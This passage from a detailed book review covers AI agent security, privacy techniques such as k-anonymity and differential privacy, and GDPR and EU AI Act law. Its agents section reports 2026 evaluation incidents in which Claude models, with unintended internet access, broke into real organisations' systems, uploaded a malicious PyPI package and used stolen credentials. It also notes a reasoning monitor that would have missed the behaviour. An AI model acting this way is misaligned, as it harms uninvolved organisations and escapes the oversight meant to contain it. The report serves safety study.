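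| In the book | In CSAF 2.0 |
|---|---|
| `affected` | `known_affected` |
| `mitigations` | `remediations` |
| `solution`, as the type of fix | `vendor_fix`, `mitigation`, `workaround` and others |
| `text`, for the description of the fix | `details` |

Software that follows the standard would look for `known_affected` and `remediations` in this document and find no affected product or fix. The mistake is surprising in a book by the chair of the CSAF committee, and the standard is a better source for a template.

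### Agents

The book gives Auto-GPT one page and excessive agency even less. Excessive agency and the next two risks on the list all begin on page 119, so excessive agency can't have much more than half a page. Prompt injection gets about three pages across two chapters.

Santos's later work gives agents far more attention. He became co-chair of the governing board of the Coalition for Secure AI, which in July 2025 published principles for designing secure agents, including human accountability, firm limits on what an agent can do, and records that let people check what it did. In October 2025 he announced Project CodeGuard, a set of security rules from Cisco meant to keep AI coding assistants from writing flaws into software. This differs from the book's main subject, which is protecting AI from attackers.

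Red teaming might have brought the book closer to misalignment, but it gets less than a page, mostly about prompts that make a model write something harmful. One sentence recommends simulating situations with bad consequences, such as "power-seeking behavior or online purchases via an API". This is the closest Chapter 5 comes to describing a test of what a model does when nobody is attacking it.

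In 2026 several companies found that their models had done harm in that situation. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and published a detailed assessment of the first three.

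The tests were hacking exercises in which a model had to find a secret on a fictional company's computer. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly left the connection open. No attacker was directing the models. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store of Python software, much as the criminals do in the FakeMedAI story. Fifteen outside machines, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages, installed it, and the model used credentials from one of the machines to enter a company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one.

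### Excessive agency and misalignment

OWASP divides excessive agency into too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The exercise required hacking tools, so those were not excessive. Internet access was a permission the models should not have had, and they worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run without a person approving their actions. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. So excessive agency, as the book describes it, was a real cause of the incidents, and limiting it would have prevented them.

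But excessive agency concerns what a model is able to do and doesn't explain why the model did it. In July the company thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the incidents also involved two forms of misalignment: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

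The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. When researchers showed other copies of the model each result from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of a real system in about 1% of its actions. The researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, with clearer signs that the internet was real. It then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the clearer signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the live internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

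The case against Opus 4.7 is weaker. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and no prompt had specified which systems were off limits. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Its behaviour looks partly like an ordinary mistake, although a careful person would have checked before breaking into a real company.

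Two further results are hard to explain by permissions alone. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models in the same kind of test. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not predict how they would behave on real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model used it to take a series of unauthorised actions.

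These failures were narrow, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but the evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate independently. OWASP's newer category of rogue agents describes the failures better than excessive agency does, but it still fits poorly because the test prompts never defined a scope.

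Santos and Radanliev advise treating the model as a potential threat because an attacker might have compromised it. That advice would have helped here as well, but it is harder to follow than it sounds. One of the company's new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

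Chapter 2 is the only other place where the book might have discussed loss of control, but it sets artificial super intelligence aside as hypothetical. The answers say that such an AI could improve itself and would raise significant moral questions, then turn to a classification of AI by function. That classification includes self-aware AI, which they also call "primarily theoretical", so the book applies its reason for leaving out superintelligence inconsistently. The omission also leaves readers with nothing on the more immediate problem that a model could break into the wrong company's computers without surpassing people at everything.

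## Privacy, ethics and law

An organisation can expose personal data by publishing a table it wrongly believes is anonymous. Chapter 6 of *Beyond the Algorithm* has examples of how to prevent this.

### Anonymous tables

Removing names from a table rarely makes it anonymous. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney took a medical database without names, matched gender, postcode and date of birth with public voter records, and identified people including the governor of Massachusetts. According to NIST, the combination of those three details is unique for 87% of Americans.

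Sweeney, in *k-anonymity*, set a stricter standard. A table is k-anonymous if every record looks the same as at least k − 1 others in the traits an outsider might already know, such as age, gender and postcode. Santos and Radanliev illustrate k = 2 with five people:

| Original record | The book's "2-anonymity" version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| 25, M, 94131 | 20–29, M, `9413*` | 20–29, hidden, `9413*` |
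| 30, F, 94131 | 30–39, F, `9413*` | 30–39, F, `9413*` |
| 25, M, 94131 | 20–29, M, `9413*` | 20–29, hidden, `9413*` |
| 28, F, 94132 | 20–29, F, `9413*` | 20–29, hidden, `9413*` |
| 30, F, 94131 | 30–39, F, `9413*` | 30–39, F, `9413*` |

The book's version fails the definition because the woman in her twenties matches nobody, so anyone who knows she is in the data can find her row. Only her record needed changing. The book's version instead blurs the other four, which already met the standard because the two men had identical records and so did the two women aged 30. Hiding gender for everyone in their twenties would fix the table, but researchers could then no longer compare young men with young women.

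A table can be 2-anonymous and still reveal sensitive information. The book's next example adds a diagnosis, and both men have cancer. Someone who knows that a particular 25-year-old man is in the table learns his diagnosis without knowing which row is his. To prevent this, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues proposed a further requirement in *ℓ-Diversity*. In its simplest form, every group of matching records must contain at least ℓ different sensitive values.

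Santos and Radanliev describe the problem correctly, but they solve it by changing the diagnoses. Their l-diversity table changes one man's cancer to flu and two women's flu to cancer. This would mislead any medical researcher who used the table, and the woman in her twenties still has her own row, which shows her diagnosis. The usual method regroups the people and leaves the diagnoses unchanged. Here the simplest solution is one group of five, aged 20–39 with gender hidden, containing two cases of cancer and three of flu. That is accurate but nearly useless, because with only five people, hiding anyone removes most of the detail.

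### Differential privacy

To use k-anonymity, a publisher has to guess what outsiders already know. Differential privacy avoids the guess by limiting how much one person's data can change the result of an analysis. Let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ in one person's data, M an analysis with some randomness in it, and S any set of possible results. The analysis is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

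P(M(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D₂) ∈ S)

A smaller ε means more privacy and less accuracy. The book uses ε = 0.5, and e^0.5 is about 1.65, so one person's data should make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. In a 2023 draft of its guidelines, NIST described values up to 1 as giving strong protection in most cases, but many real systems use values between 1 and 20. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) published the final version as *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*.

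The ε values for repeated analyses of the same data add up, so ten analyses at ε = 0.5 can total 5. An organisation therefore has to budget for all the questions it plans to answer.

The book's program estimates the average age of people with a disease. Its data covers four people, aged 25, 30, 45 and 50. All except the 30-year-old have the disease, so the true average is (25 + 45 + 50) / 3 = 40. The program then adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity (the most that one person could change the answer) divided by ε. Santos and Radanliev set the sensitivity to 25, the difference between the oldest and youngest ages, which gives a scale of 50 when ε is 0.5.

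In half of all runs, the Laplace noise exceeds 34.7 years (its scale times ln 2) in either direction, so the published average is below 5.3 or above 74.7. In about 22% of runs, the average is negative. The caption calls the example "oversimplistic", which is fair for a dataset of four people. The more serious fault is that the program isn't differentially private.

The fault is in the sensitivity. The youngest and oldest ages belong to particular people, as *Conciliating Privacy and Utility in Data Releases via Individual Differential Privacy* (2023) points out, so the amount of noise depends on the data it is supposed to hide. If all four people were 40, the sensitivity would be zero and the program would publish the exact answer. If the 50-year-old in the original data were 90 instead, the sensitivity would rise to 65 and the noise scale to 130. The program would then publish an average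 above 500 in about 1.6% of runs, compared with 0.005% for the original data. Changing one person's age would therefore make that result more than 300 times as likely, when the limit is 1.65 times.

NIST's *Summation and Average Queries* explains a simple repair, which works as follows for this example:

1. Choose limits without looking at the data, such as 0 and 100 years, and move any age outside them to the nearest limit.
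2. Add up the ages of the people with the disease. One person can change this sum by at most 100, so with ε = 0.25 the noise scale is 400.
3. Count those people. One person can change the count by at most 1, so with ε = 0.25 the noise scale is 4.
4. Divide the noisy sum by the noisy count.

The two values of ε add up to 0.5, and the division causes no further privacy loss because it uses only results that are already private. With three patients the answer is worthless, since the true sum is only 120. With 10,000 patients of the same average age, the result would usually be within a few weeks of the true average.

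*Universal Private Estimators* (2021) gives a more direct formula for the average of n values between fixed limits, with a noise scale of (upper limit − lower limit) / (ε × n). This adds less noise, but it requires n to be public. In the book's example, n is the number of people with the disease, which is private.

Differential privacy protects people from the consequences of being in the data, but even a correct program can't protect them from what researchers learn about people like them. If a study finds that a disease mostly affects people in their forties, an insurer may draw conclusions about a 45-year-old who never took part.

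### Ethical challenges and remedies

A table in Chapter 1 lists eight ethical challenges of AI: bias and discrimination, lack of transparency, loss of privacy, unemployment, unclear responsibility for harm, manipulation and misinformation, security risks, and unequal access. The main remedies in Chapter 7 are consent, transparency, fairness and human oversight. They deal best with bias, privacy and responsibility. For unemployment, the table mentions assistance and retraining, but the Chapter 7 remedies don't cover it.

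To improve fairness, the book recommends "fairness-aware algorithms" and more varied training data. Another Chapter 7 table applies the idea to seven fields, including hiring, credit and criminal sentencing, but its column of practical applications mostly lists aims, such as reducing disparities. A developer would first need to decide what fairness means, because reasonable definitions conflict.

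Suppose a court uses a program to predict who will reoffend. In group A, 50 of 100 people will do so, and in group B, 20 of 100. In each group, the program catches 80% of the future reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags really do reoffend. By these two measures, it treats the groups equally. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who would not have reoffended, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5%, so the rate of false warnings is four times as high in group A. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can make all three percentages equal, so someone has to choose which kind of fairness matters most.

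Human oversight is also hard to make effective. Santos and Radanliev sensibly warn that people may adopt a program's suggestions without thinking about them, in which case adding a person to the process may change nothing. The EU's Court of Justice faced this problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score, so a lender's formal sign-off doesn't exempt the score from the rules on such decisions.

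The remedies can also conflict. In a Chapter 7 diagram, Santos and Radanliev recommend both differential privacy and data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping as little personal data as possible. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes a tension between the two. Differential privacy limits each person's effect on a result, so an organisation must know which records belong to the same person and may have to keep identifying details it could otherwise delete. If it treats each browser cookie as a separate person, someone who often clears their cookies for privacy gets the least protection.

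The book's answers recommend "striking a balance" in such cases but give no method for finding one. This is clearest when explaining an AI's decisions conflicts with keeping its workings secret. According to the Chapter 7 answers, an organisation should help people understand how its AI reaches decisions. According to the Chapter 8 answers, it can protect its algorithms, datasets and training techniques as trade secrets by restricting access to them. A lender that refuses someone a loan could follow the first answer and explain how its AI reached the decision, or follow the second and keep that information secret.

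The Court of Justice decided a case like this in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data, and that a complex formula would not count as one. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

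This method is workable because someone independent can weigh the two interests without publishing the secret. The ruling came too late for the book, but Santos and Radanliev could have told readers that the preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already said that trade secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

### Consent and the GDPR

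In the Chapter 8 answers, consent is one of five key requirements of the GDPR for organisations that use AI. This is a common misunderstanding. Article 6 allows an organisation to use personal data on any of six legal grounds. Consent is one, and the others are a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. A Chapter 7 table repeats the mistake in more detail by listing eight types of data that "require informed consent". Asking for consent may often be good ethics, but the law treats these types differently:

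| Data in the book's table | GDPR article | Role of consent |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, sexual orientation, political, religious, racial or ethnic | 9 | Use is forbidden without an exception; explicit consent is one of several |
| Biometric | 9, if used to identify someone | The same |
| Criminal records | 10 | Not enough alone; an official authority must control the use, or a law must authorise it |
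| Financial | 6 | One of the six grounds |

A hospital that followed the book's table exactly could not open the records of an unconscious patient, who cannot consent. An employer might make the opposite mistake and assume that a signed consent form is enough to collect criminal records.

Consent is especially impractical for language models, whose developers collect text written by millions of people they can't contact. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, addressed this in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It confirmed that no legal ground ranks above the others and set out how a developer might rely on legitimate interests. The test has three steps, which a company that wants to train a chatbot on public forum posts could apply like this:

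1. Identify a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. Developing a chatbot to help users can qualify.
2. Show that the data is necessary. If fewer posts or less personal ones would do, the company should use those.
3. Weigh the interest against the rights of the people who wrote the posts. It matters whether they could reasonably expect this use, what privacy settings the forum offered, and whether they even know their posts are public.

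Sensitive data faces a further restriction even when its use passes this test. The EDPB repeats a Court of Justice ruling that if an organisation collects a mixed set of data and can't separate the items, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the Article 9 ban, unless an exception applies. A public post doesn't prove that its author meant to make their health or religion public. A developer that scrapes the web may therefore also need an Article 9 exception, which is harder to find than an alternative to consent.

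The opinion also covers trained models, whose parameters can contain personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance is insignificant that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or get it through ordinary queries. Regulators should consider membership inference among the risks. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but can prove that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it. This gives developers a reason to remove personal data, but a developer who broke the law in training might keep the model, although regulators can still punish the original offence.

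The Chapter 8 answers also list "additional elements" for GDPR compliance in 2023, including data minimisation, people's rights over their data, and breach notification. All three had already applied since the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

### AI laws since 2023

The book includes a table summarizing AI regulation in the EU, the UK, the US and India in 2023. EU regulation has changed the most since then. The Artificial Intelligence Act was still a proposal when Santos and Radanliev wrote about it, and it became law in 2024. The Act still sets stricter rules for riskier systems, as they describe, but its timetable has changed.

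In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone some of the rules, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists 27 July as the date the amendments took effect. The dates below come from Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

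| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI; duty to promote AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | General application of the Act, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit |
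| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The delay gives European standards bodies time to write technical standards for complying with the Act. Until it ends, the Act's main safeguards don't apply to several of the uses that worry Santos and Radanliev most, including hiring and credit scoring, although existing privacy and discrimination laws still cover them.

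The amendments also address the conflict between fairness and privacy, which the book leaves unresolved. A company can't easily check whether a hiring program disadvantages an ethnic group unless it knows the applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amended Act widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. Lawmakers have thus given fairness somewhat more weight in those cases.

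The UK row correctly lists the five principles of the government's 2023 policy paper, including safety, fairness and a way to challenge decisions. The paper left existing regulators to apply the principles and created no new legal duties. Parliament has since passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions but kept people's right to contest them and ask for human intervention.

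The book's entry for the US lists three federal laws, which cover credit reports, health information and consumer finance. All three predate modern language models, and the entry leaves out state laws, even though state lawmakers have been more active. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Three months later President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

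The India row mentions only a committee working on a framework. In November 2025, India's government published AI governance guidelines that rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. The row also omits the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which India passed in August 2023. The government issued the Act's detailed rules in November 2025, and they take effect in phases.

Another table lists eight "globally accepted" compliance frameworks. One is California's privacy law, which isn't global. The table says this law binds every organisation that collects Californians' data, but it exempts most small businesses and non-profits. The table also includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is useful but isn't about AI, and omits NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023 that divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. It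 also omits ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, but this is easier to excuse because the standard came out in December 2023, a month before the book.

### Liability and copyright

Santos and Radanliev write that product liability laws "potentially" cover AI systems. A new EU directive removes much of this doubt by treating software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely but the product's technical complexity makes it too hard for the injured person to prove. The directive covers harm such as injury, property damage and destroyed data. Someone who loses a job offer because of a biased program would need to rely on other laws.

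According to the Chapter 8 answers, human ingenuity is crucial in deciding whether AI-generated content qualifies for copyright. In March 2025, a US appeals court likewise held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author. Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. The court did not decide how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI's help, which is the question most writers and artists face.
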